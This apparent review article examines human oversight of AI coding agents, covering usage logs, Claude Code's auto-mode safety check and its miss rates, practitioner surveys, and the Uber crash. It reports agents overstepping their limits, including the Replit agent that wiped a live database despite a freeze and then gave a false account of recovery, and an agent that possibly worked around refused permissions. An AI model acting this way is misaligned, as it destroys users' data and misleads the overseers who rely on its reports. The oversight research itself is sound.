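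On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Separate figures are more informative than a single share of all decisions, but the manager might divide planning from execution differently. Choosing which payment terms to keep in a merge would probably count as execution, although she may care about that choice more than about the overall plan.

The number of actions per prompt varied with who made the decisions. The average was about 10, but it fell to about eight when users made over 80% of the execution decisions and rose to about 16 when the agent made over 80% of the planning decisions.

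It also rose with the user's expertise in the task, which is different from experience with the agent. An accountant who has never programmed can be an expert if she knows exactly which rules a script must follow. Claude rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale, based on how precise their directions were, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them.

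| | Novice | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per prompt | 5 | 12 (expert) |
| Words of output per prompt | 600 | 3,200 (expert) |
| Sessions with verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success in sessions that ran into trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| Sessions in trouble that ended with no code and no success | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

After Anthropic adjusted for the kind and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions. That comes to about 41% more over four steps, compared with about 140% in the unadjusted figures. The success rates in the table already include similar adjustments.

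The link between expertise and success has a further weakness, because Claude judged both from the same transcript. A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had reached their goal and there was hard evidence, such as a passed test. Asking the agent to run tests may raise a user's expertise rating and, if the tests pass, also provide the evidence for a verified success. That user could then score higher on both measures than someone who got equally good code without testing it. Anthropic checked some of the classifications against automatic records and found that more than 90% of sessions labelled as creating or changing code had changed some, but this doesn't confirm the expertise ratings.

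Even so, the large gap between novices and everyone else is plausible, and it matters for delegation because people who know the task seem able to hand over more work at a time without worse results. The same limit on actions per prompt for every user would restrict these people most, while a novice can get into trouble after five actions.

### More agents than one person can watch

Some users have started to hand over much larger tasks. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied logs from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, the share had risen to 25.6%. A language model estimated these times from the text of the requests.

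The Codex study doesn't report approvals or interruptions, so it can't be used to check Anthropic's two curves. It does report how many agents people run at once. During one week in June 2026, about two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran more than one at a time. Among OpenAI staff, 10.7% never ran more than one, and 28.6% had five or more running simultaneously at some point.

The heaviest 1% of users at OpenAI ran at least about 71 hours of agent work a day, more than one person could monitor as it happened. Someone who spent a ten-hour day only watching would have about eight and a half minutes for each hour of agent work. The median employee ran agents for 2.5 hours a day and could in principle have watched everything. Johnston and colleagues point out that OpenAI's staff are unusual because their use is unrestricted and they know the models well.

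*AI Agent Autonomy*, from Jellyfish Research, tries to estimate supervision directly from Claude Code logs. Jellyfish sells software for measuring engineering work. Supervision counts as low when the person is active for at most 30% of a turn's duration. It was low in 9% of turns outside the longest 10%, but in 83% of the longest 0.1%.

That contrast partly results from how supervision is measured. A person who types for a minute is counted as active half the time if the agent then works for a minute, but the same typing counts as low supervision if the agent works for an hour. The logs also don't show whether a person is reading every step or is away from the computer. Jellyfish Research acknowledges that it can't tell an interruption from a message that adds context.

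Data from Anthropic's public API, through which other companies build agents, are less affected by this problem. Some form of human involvement was visible in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic treats both figures as upper limits, because its classifier sometimes mislabelled actions as having human involvement. Anthropic suggests the share is lower on complex tasks because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and because these tasks may come from more experienced users.

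### An automated check in place of most prompts

Anthropic responded to the limits of step-by-step approval by changing the default setting. On 14 August 2026, it made what it calls auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. On 22 October, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on these plans the following week. People who have chosen a different setting keep it, and administrators of large organisations get notice before the default changes for them.

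In auto mode, unlike full auto-approve, a second AI model can block an action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this model doesn't check file reads and searches, or edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. It checks most other actions, such as shell commands. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged.

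The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. It must decide whether the user authorised that particular action. If a user says "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development, and the agent starts deleting them from a shared server, the check should block the deletion because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Similarly, telling the clean-up agent to tidy the customer records wouldn't authorise it to delete customers from them.

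When the check blocks an action, the agent learns why and either looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to permission prompts. The check should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

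In tests on Anthropic employees' real work, auto mode's check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

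At these rates, if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, about five out of six blocks are false alarms. But the agent usually finds another approach by itself after a block, so most false alarms never reach the user.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has introduced a similar check as the default for new users. Cursor reports in Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption for the user. The check can open files, so it can inspect the program that a harmless-looking command runs. But Gomes and McPeak don't publish how many dangerous actions it misses, so the low number of interruptions is weak evidence of safety.

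### What Anthropic's production data can support

Anthropic justified the new default partly with its study of 1,053 testers and partly with figures from ordinary use. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, but rejected 39% of the plans the agent asked them to approve. Anthropic thinks many people approve prompts by reflex.

The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, since an attentive person would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the actions were fine. Most refusals must have reasons other than danger, such as the user not wanting the command. If users refused only dangerous commands and caught them at the testers' rate of 13.6%, a refusal rate of 3% would mean that about 22% of all commands were dangerous.

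Users reject 39% of plans, so they are clearly still willing to disagree with the agent. But a plan gives them more to disagree with than a command does, because it raises questions of preference as well as safety, and they may reject one just to add a detail. The difference in rejection rates is therefore better evidence for consulting people about plans than for the claim that they ignore commands.

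Many users had already removed prompts themselves. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and about half of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python to run, which is close to allowing everything. Auto mode ignores rules that broad and sends the commands to the check.

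The new default's effect on control therefore depends on how people used the agent before. Users who read every prompt now make fewer decisions and depend on a check that misses some errors. Auto mode adds a check for those who had bypassed them all, but only if they accept the switch, because it doesn't automatically replace a setting that someone has chosen.

The most direct evidence concerns harm and comes from sessions in May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems flagged for review. Anthropic used only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model rated how severe any harmful action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database.

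These percentages describe flagged sessions, not all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of sessions with manual approval and 3% of those in auto mode, serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions, which reverses the order. The order reverses if the systems flag auto-mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, and Anthropic doesn't publish how often they flag each kind.

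Auto mode was also optional in May and June, so the people who chose it may have been more skilled or worked on projects where less could go wrong. But if sessions in auto mode are longer, they offer more opportunities for harm, and a lower rate would be more impressive. The model that rated the harm might also miss the same kinds of action that the check misses, which would make auto mode look better than it is.

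The difference is large enough to take seriously, and it is in the same direction as the result of the experiment with testers. It supports using auto mode in place of the way many people handled prompts, but not in place of careful review of a few well-chosen prompts.

### Active monitoring or weakened oversight

Anthropic concluded from the February data that experienced users still oversee agents, but instead of approving each action, they watch what the agent does and step in when it matters. Anthropic therefore advises lawmakers against requiring a person to approve every action, and recommends asking whether people can monitor the agent and intervene.

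Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that working with agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. An agent produces more plans, actions and text than a person can take in, so people rely on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent summary. Like Bainbridge, Mitchell and colleagues expect unused skills to fade, but they also describe a feedback loop: if developers train agents on people's approvals, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The next agent will then be even harder to oversee.

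Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and don't show that it has happened. Much of their other evidence comes from chatbots, older automation and people's own accounts of losing concentration. They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise. This is a good reason to expect agents to be harder to oversee, but showing that oversight gets worse with use would require data on how people's performance changes.

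Mitchell and colleagues propose measuring how often people disagree with the agent. If disagreement declines over time or as tasks get more complex, people may be giving in. By this measure, Anthropic's users don't seem to be giving in, because their interruptions increased with both experience and task complexity. But among Anthropic's own employees, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic attributes this fall to the agent's better performance. Mitchell and colleagues could interpret it as growing acquiescence, although the doubled success rate, which Claude judged, is some evidence against that interpretation.

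A change in how often users interrupt an agent to correct it doesn't show whether they are catching a larger or smaller share of its errors unless we also know how many they missed. Suppose a new user gives the agent easy tasks, on which it goes wrong in 6% of turns, and she stops half of these errors. A year later, she gives it harder tasks, on which it goes wrong in 20% of turns, and she stops 30% of these errors. Her corrective interruptions have doubled from 3% to 6% of turns, even though her catch rate has fallen from 50% to 30%.

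The public logs provide the closest thing to a count of missed errors. Baumann and colleagues counted the new security flaws in the code that developers saved to their projects, using a program that searches for known kinds of flaw.

| Who wrote the saved code | New flaws per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| The person wrote all of it | 0.12 |
| Both wrote some | 0.15 |
| The agent wrote more than 99% | 0.47 |

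Users pushed back about equally often in all three kinds of session, so frequent objections didn't prevent the higher rate of flaws. This is more consistent with weakened oversight than with effective monitoring. But it doesn't show that users' abilities had declined, because they may have chosen not to review the code.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. If the overall rate of 0.13 pools all lines, sessions in which the agent wrote almost all the code contributed at most about 6% of the lines, although they made up 41% of sessions. A few very large additions by people, such as imported files, could therefore have lowered the human rate. People may also leave more of the work to agents on the kinds of project where flaws are common.

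The change of default allows a better test of Anthropic's interpretation. Before August, new users normally saw a prompt for each action, so their low interruption rate could reflect either the prompts or their inexperience. Many new users now start without most of those prompts. If they interrupt in about 9% of turns from their first week, the earlier rise probably came mostly from the absence of prompts. If they start near 5% and interrupt more over the following months, experience matters as well. The check complicates this comparison because it blocks some actions that users would otherwise have stopped. Neither of Anthropic's two announcements reports the result.

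Even that test wouldn't show how much people miss. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors and tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much. They warn that such records are workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse them to judge performance. Users in auto mode see few prompts, so the planted errors would have to go into the agent's finished work, where these users now do most of their checking.

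## What users and designers say in interviews, surveys and workshops

Researchers have to ask users why they approved a command. A log can show the approval, but not whether the user trusted the agent, was in a hurry or thought the command could do little harm.

### Four forms of oversight work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All of the developers used coding agents at least weekly, and 12 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The researchers asked them what they did before, during and after an agent's run, and identified four forms of oversight work.

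| Form | What developers did | What they found difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | Listed things the agent must not delete or use, and wrote standing instructions about the project | They knew little about how the agent worked and felt they had little control over it |
| Joint planning | Drafted a plan with the agent, split the task into small parts and sometimes wrote the key piece of code themselves | Judging how much detail the agent needed |
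| Monitoring during the run | Glanced at the agent's actions and stated reasons | Getting the agent back on track after a mistake |
| Review afterwards | Read the changes, ran tests and asked for corrections | Understanding code they hadn't written, and reviewing it again after every correction |

Dhanorkar and colleagues acknowledge that the division partly reflects the order of the questions. But it draws attention to work that researchers would miss if they only counted approvals and interruptions. If the manager forbids deletions and discusses the freight firms with the clean-up agent before it starts, she may rarely need to interrupt it.

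Planning together is difficult because agents don't fill gaps in a request as an experienced colleague would. One developer described a plan to travel from X to Y with a stop at T. An agent might write code for only that journey and leave out a setting the program also needs, the length of the stop. Similarly, the request to "merge the duplicates" doesn't include the fact that payment terms matter, so the clean-up agent lacks that information.

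The developers rarely monitored agents during a run. They had split their tasks into small parts, so most runs were short. When something went wrong, they often noticed it from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One said that a redirected agent didn't get back on track, so the only solution was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

### Shortcuts in reviewing finished work

Developers spoke most about reviewing finished work, and admitted to four shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, that code was correct if it passed its tests, and that a quick look would reveal any problems. They also trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding it "looked legit".

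Experiments give good reason to doubt the first assumption. In the Plan-Then-Execute experiment, the agent failed in about a third of the cases where its plan was flawless, although it ran on an old model. Tests are more reliable, but only for failures that someone thought of. For example, a test that checks that no customer's name or address has disappeared could still pass after the clean-up agent has wrongly merged the two freight accounts.

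One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. If each agent gets 10% of merges wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same merge only 1% of the time. But two agents given the same matching tax number will probably make the same mistake about the freight firm.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because agents produce more than people can fully review. But the interviews can't show how many errors developers miss because of the shortcuts.

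### How practitioners judge a permission request

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to permission prompts. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. The survey's answer options came from the interviews, so the percentages show how many respondents said those answers applied to them.

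Practitioners considered how much harm an action could do, how far it reached and whether it fitted the task. They also considered how well they knew the agent and where it was running.

| Request | Response | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| Action in an isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| Access with clear limits | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
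| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| Action that doesn't fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
| Access to sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
| Access to email or other personal information | Would never grant | 58.9% |
| Administrator rights | Would never grant | 56.1% |

These rules can conflict, as when the clean-up agent requests read-only access to the customer database, which contains personal information. A prompt that mentions only reading encourages users to give the most lenient response.

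Of the respondents, 47.7% said they read permission prompts carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that, with three hours to deliver some work, they decided to read nothing, test the result and release it. The log of that session would look like that of someone who trusted the agent. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference. Agents that learn from approvals, such as Hedwig, face this problem.

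The survey also found more monitoring than Dhanorkar and colleagues did, with 69.2% of respondents saying they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents during a run. The two results may still be consistent, because the survey took place a year later and someone who steps in once a month could select the same answer as someone who watches every run.

### What practitioners lack when they decide

Most respondents (62.6%) had questioned whether an agent was really doing what it claimed. More than half (57.9%) wanted permanent logs, and 45.8% wanted to see which files and other resources the agent had accessed. Yet 42.1% sometimes skipped the agent's stated reasons because they had too little time, were tired or had too much to read. Respondents seem to want a record they can consult when necessary, rather than more text to read while the agent is working.

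Practitioners also cared whether they could undo an action. One relied on backups and preferred to delete files personally. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission prompts show whether and how an action can be undone.

Refusing a request can also be ambiguous. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals. If the manager refuses a request to merge the freight accounts, the agent might send both branches' invoices to one address, with much the same effect. She needs a way to reject the whole approach as well as the single action.

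An agent can also do more than the user asked while staying within its permissions. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, but it changed others too.

Finer control over permissions, which 56.1% of respondents wanted, might have prevented this. But people don't always use such control well. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. People's own rules blocked fewer overreaching actions than either case-by-case approval or an automated reviewer. People set most of their rules to "ask", and most of the overreaching actions had a person's explicit approval.

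### Careful review of code but not of actions

For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed developers in August and September 2026 through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing those that were incomplete, duplicated, suspiciously fast or otherwise unreliable.

Of the 203 developers, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A developer can read every line the agent writes and still miss that it deleted a file or read a password. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited the agent's actions.

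Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents didn't report more careful approvals. Among them, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't heard of such problems. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions. The question doesn't measure carelessness exactly, since a quick look can be enough for a familiar, harmless action.

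The developers also rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, from documentation to security. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in ratings, and differences between kinds of work only about 2%. If a company lets employees choose these settings, an agent's autonomy may depend more on who is using it than on what could go wrong. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on permissions.

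### Conditions for more autonomy

Wu and colleagues also asked what would make developers willing to give agents more autonomy, and 175 gave answers that the researchers could classify. An answer could fall into several categories.

| Condition | What developers wanted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Correct work that fits the project | 66% |
| Observable | A view of what the agent does and why | 35% |
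| Bounded | Permissions, approval points and protection for sensitive data | 34% |
| Reversible | Ways to undo mistakes or limit the damage | 19% |

In 104 answers (59%), respondents asked for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. The three terms come from one respondent who wanted all three. The categories add up to 155 mentions across the 104 answers, so at most 25 answers can have included all three.

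Wu and colleagues also asked developers what one thing they would fix or add. Among the 90 who answered both this question and the one about autonomy, 32% mentioned limits in their answer about autonomy and 12% in their answer about improvements. For observability, the shares were 28% and 14%. Reliability came up about equally often in both. Asking for just one improvement may explain some of the difference, but people seem to care more about limits and observability when they imagine giving up authority.

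Surprisingly few people mentioned reversibility, though a backup helps even when the person has missed the error. Asking people about their conditions shows what would make them comfortable, which may not be what would protect them most.

### Less work but demanding supervision

Most developers (83%) agreed that agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. A designer who asked only about total workload would miss how demanding supervision can be.

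Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks tended to agree more. The relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It doesn't show which came first. Busy developers may let unclear code through, or code they never understood may make later monitoring harder. Agreement had a similar relationship with how demanding respondents found handling approval requests and other interruptions, but not with how demanding they found the other eight supervision activities.

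### Who does the work, and who decides

Outside software development, people may have other reasons for keeping control. For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. The researchers wrote 45 imaginary situations in nine areas of life, and each person judged one from each area. On a scale from 0 (the AI should do nothing) to 4 (the AI should do everything), people on average wanted the most automation for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37), and the least for mental health and emotional support (1.51).

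Wheeler and colleagues argue that a single scale of this kind combines four separate choices. The manager could answer each of them differently.

| Choice | Question | The manager's possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | How much of the work does the agent do? | It carries out nearly all the merges |
| Collaboration | How closely does the person stay involved? | She discusses doubtful cases with it every day |
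| Leadership | Who directs the work? | The agent chooses which records to compare next |
| Authority | Who makes the final decision? | She decides about every freight account |

People separate these choices because the parts of a task matter to them for different reasons. Comparing calendars is tedious, but confirming an appointment commits them to attending. One participant wanted the agent to coordinate the times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". In answers about scheduling appointments, 77% wanted the agent to do the task itself. In answers about emotional distress, 92% wanted help or support, and one person described the AI as a sounding board.

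The ratings partly support the distinction. People who wanted the AI to take more of a lead also wanted it to do more of the work. But once the analysis accounted for trust and other factors, how much collaboration people thought a task needed was unrelated to how much they wanted the AI to do, so someone can want the AI to do most of the work and also to stay closely involved themselves.

The evidence about authority is more limited, because it comes only from written answers to a question about how the AI should perform the task. Only people who wanted the AI to do at least some of the task were asked this question. Wheeler and colleagues describe a recurring wish to keep the final decision, but only 8.8% of the answers they classified explicitly mentioned review, approval or a similar right. Other respondents may have taken such rights for granted.

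### Tasks people want to keep

An agent that does a task perfectly can still take away something the person values. People who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted slightly less of it. One extra point of worry on a five-point scale went with wanting 0.08 points less automation, while one extra point of trust in the AI went with wanting 0.47 points more. Wheeler and colleagues suggest that learning, creative work and personal decisions can matter to people's identity and sense of accomplishment. An agent could still take over the tedious parts, for example by formatting someone's photographs and letting the person choose which to print.

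Developers also keep tasks for themselves for practical reasons. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 59% said they worked without an agent when that would be faster or easier, and 51% did so when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. The second finding partly answers Bainbridge's worry about fading skills, although it doesn't show whether developers practised often enough.

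Wheeler and colleagues used only hypothetical situations. Someone who expects to enjoy meal planning may feel differently after a month of cooking for three children, and someone who expects to delegate all their messages may change their mind after the agent offends a friend.

### What people can't report about themselves

Self-reports are the best evidence of what someone values, how tiring they find supervision and why they approved something. For example, only a manager can say that she wants to make decisions about freight accounts herself, even if an agent would decide correctly.

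A reviewer can't report the errors she missed. Suppose two reviewers each remember stopping five wrong merges last month. If one received 6 wrong merges and the other 50, they caught 83% and 10% of them, but both would report five in a survey.

People may also overestimate how well they understand an agent. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.0% of respondents said they fully understood its behaviour. Almost half of the 18 interviewees, who had to describe their understanding in conversation, said it was partial or absent. The survey and interviews used different samples, but Salerno and colleagues warn that people usually overrate their own understanding.

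Wu and colleagues cite a clearer example from a study by Becker and colleagues, in which experienced developers believed AI tools had made them faster, although they took 19% longer. The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown may no longer apply. The study still shows that regular users can misjudge how a tool affects their own work, so a statement such as "I check every prompt" also needs testing.

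### Guidelines from experts and earlier research

*Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2026) presents 24 guidelines for teams of people and agents based on language models. The researchers began with a workshop in which 15 experts in human-AI teaming watched a video of OpenAI's Operator and discussed what such an agent would need. The researchers then extracted 481 recommendations from 93 papers and combined them with the experts' ideas into 27 guidelines. After ten more experts checked these guidelines, the researchers reduced them to 24, mainly by merging similar ones.

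Five of the guidelines directly concern information, explanation and delegation. The table compares them with what experts said in the workshop and with experiments on related questions.

| Guideline | Related view in the workshop | Related experiment |
|---|---|---|
| "Inform your teammate about your capabilities and limitations" | The agent should describe its capabilities at the start | Biswas and colleagues suggested showing reliability for each task, but didn't test it |
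| "Provide data sources, uncertainty indicators and feedback channels" | The agent should name its sources and say how trustworthy they are | People chose between vehicle plans best when they saw outcomes and uncertainty |
| "Enable team situational awareness through transparent execution" | Explanations should cover the steps, but not every click | A redesigned trace hardly changed how accurately people judged results |
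| "Align proactive behaviours with the team's operational style" | The agent should consult the user when unsure, at the right moment | Checkpoints saved time, mainly when errors came early |
| "Break down and scaffold the task collaboratively" | People and agents should align their understanding | Editing helped people fix a faulty plan, but made good plans worse |

The 93 papers support the guidelines indirectly. Few studies examined language-model agents in teams, so Yurrita and colleagues searched more broadly for research on people working with language models. When a paper gave no recommendation, they derived one from its findings. For example, one paper found that AI characters should have emotional intelligence, so they recommended building it in. The experts who checked the guidelines questioned whether this was desirable, and in the final version agents should adapt to people's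 emotional needs only "when appropriate".

The check tested whether the guidelines were clear, relevant and useful for generating ideas. Each expert read about a failure involving an imaginary agent and suggested how the guidelines could have prevented it. The guidelines seemed relevant to agents for coding and legal work, but less so to travel and health assistants. Nobody used the guidelines to build a team, so the check can't show that they prevent failures.

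The experts also warned that step-by-step explanations and lists of sources could increase overreliance. In response, Yurrita and colleagues replaced "explanations" with "information" in one guideline about checking the output. That alone won't solve the problem, because a list of respectable sources can also lead someone to skip checking.

### Seven qualities of collaboration

An earlier list, in Cila's *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations* (2022), draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people act together. According to Bratman, people who collaborate are committed to a joint activity, respond to each other's intentions and actions, and are ready to help each other. Cila organises research on agents around these conditions and identifies seven qualities for designers to consider: agreed rules of conduct, a division of tasks, a balance between the agent's autonomy and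 the person's control, an understandable agent, shared knowledge, offering help, and asking for help. The paper includes eleven questions to help designers apply these qualities.

Bratman also requires that the partners' plans fit together, which a shared goal does not guarantee. In Cila's example, two flatmates agree to clean the living room, but one insists on buying environmentally friendly products and the other wants to use the cheap ones they already have. Similarly, the manager and the clean-up agent both want accurate records, but the agent plans one account for each tax number and she wants one for each branch that pays separately. They could discover this conflict before the first merge by comparing their plans.

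Both lists cover delegation, making the agent understandable and coordinating the work. This overlap isn't independent support for those points, because Yurrita and colleagues gave the workshop participants Cila's considerations as a starting point. The participants thought existing guidance didn't sufficiently cover what people should do and how a team changes over time. The new guidelines therefore also include advice for human team members, team designers and organisations. Organisations, for example, are advised to audit their teams regularly.

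Bratman's account and the workshop participants' views differ most on authority. Bratman's account covers two equal partners and leaves out groups in which one person is in charge, whereas the participants stressed that people and agents are not equals. Flatmates who disagree about cleaning products have to negotiate, but a manager should be able to overrule an agent without having to persuade it.

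## Case reports of human-agent teams that failed or held

A manager with the authority to overrule an agent can do so only if she learns of the problem in time and her order takes effect. In a fatal crash in 2018, the person in charge learned of the danger too late. In 2025, an agent deleted a company's live database although its user had told it to change nothing. Cases like these show that a team can fail in a particular way, but not how often it does.

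### An alert 0.2 seconds before impact

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car hit a woman at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk, and she died.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and from a camera that filmed the operator. The operator had much the same job as someone who monitors an agent during a long run, although the car didn't run on a language model.

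| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her, but classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up at about 1 second |
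| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Takes the steering wheel |

The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path.

Uber had designed the one-second pause for emergencies that required hard braking. During the pause, the system could check that the danger was real, or the operator could take over. Uber had also limited the system to about three quarters of the braking force available on that road. If that much braking could prevent a collision, the system braked after the pause. If it couldn't, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

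The decision about when to alert the operator was central to the crash. Uber relied on her to handle emergencies, but the system didn't alert her when one began. Uber said it included the pause because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. That is a reason to delay braking, but a much weaker reason to delay an alert. In Horvitz's terms, a needless chime does far less harm than a needless emergency stop, so the system should chime at a much lower probability of danger than it requires for braking. Uber would still have had to limit false chimes, because operators might learn to ignore them, just as people with approval fatigue ignore permission prompts.

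An alert at the start of the pause would probably not have been enough. About 19 minutes earlier, the system had warned the operator that it was about to disengage, and she took control three seconds later. If she had needed as long in the emergency, the alert would have had to come well before the system predicted a collision. The system had already been changing its classification of the object for about four seconds. An alert based on those changes might have come in time, but the NTSB doesn't report how often they occurred when there was no danger.

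### How the operator became the last safeguard

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react to prevent the crash.

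The investigators describe this distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine poorly, especially one that rarely fails. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode, so Bainbridge's argument about monitoring applies. But the show was already playing when the trip began, so her attention didn't simply fade over half an hour, and a shorter shift alone might not have prevented the crash.

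Uber had removed other safeguards. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then simplified the recording with a tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars.

The car, a Volvo, came with its own collision warning and automatic brakes. Uber had these switch off whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its automatic brakes prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, got similar results with a real car and a moving dummy.

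Uber could have used recordings from the camera in each car to find out how well the operator was monitoring the road, but supervisors rarely watched them. Uber's rules banned phones and required operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, and the recordings showed whether they obeyed. In the ten months or so before March 2018, supervisors' checks identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's recordings before the crash. A few months earlier, she had received a performance reward for professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which measures whether someone is watching the road.

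When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited the speed to 25 mph. It removed the one-second pause and kept Volvo's automatic braking switched on. A new camera system sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber's own simulation suggested that its newer software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Several of these changes might each have saved the woman's life, so we can't tell from this case which matters most.

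### A freeze that existed only in words

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, which lets people create software by describing what they want. Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, reported on the project in public posts.

He had told the agent to make no changes without permission. Heise online's *Artificial intelligence* describes his screenshots, which show this rule in the project's instruction file, along with a requirement to show every proposed change first. According to Fortune (2025), the project was also under a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any changes to the live system. The agent still ran a command that wiped the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

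The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling the database back to an earlier state. A news report in the AI Incident Database quotes his later post that the rollback had worked. He went back to using the agent, and on 20 July he again failed to get it to freeze the code. He wrote of apps of this kind that "there is no way to enforce a code freeze".

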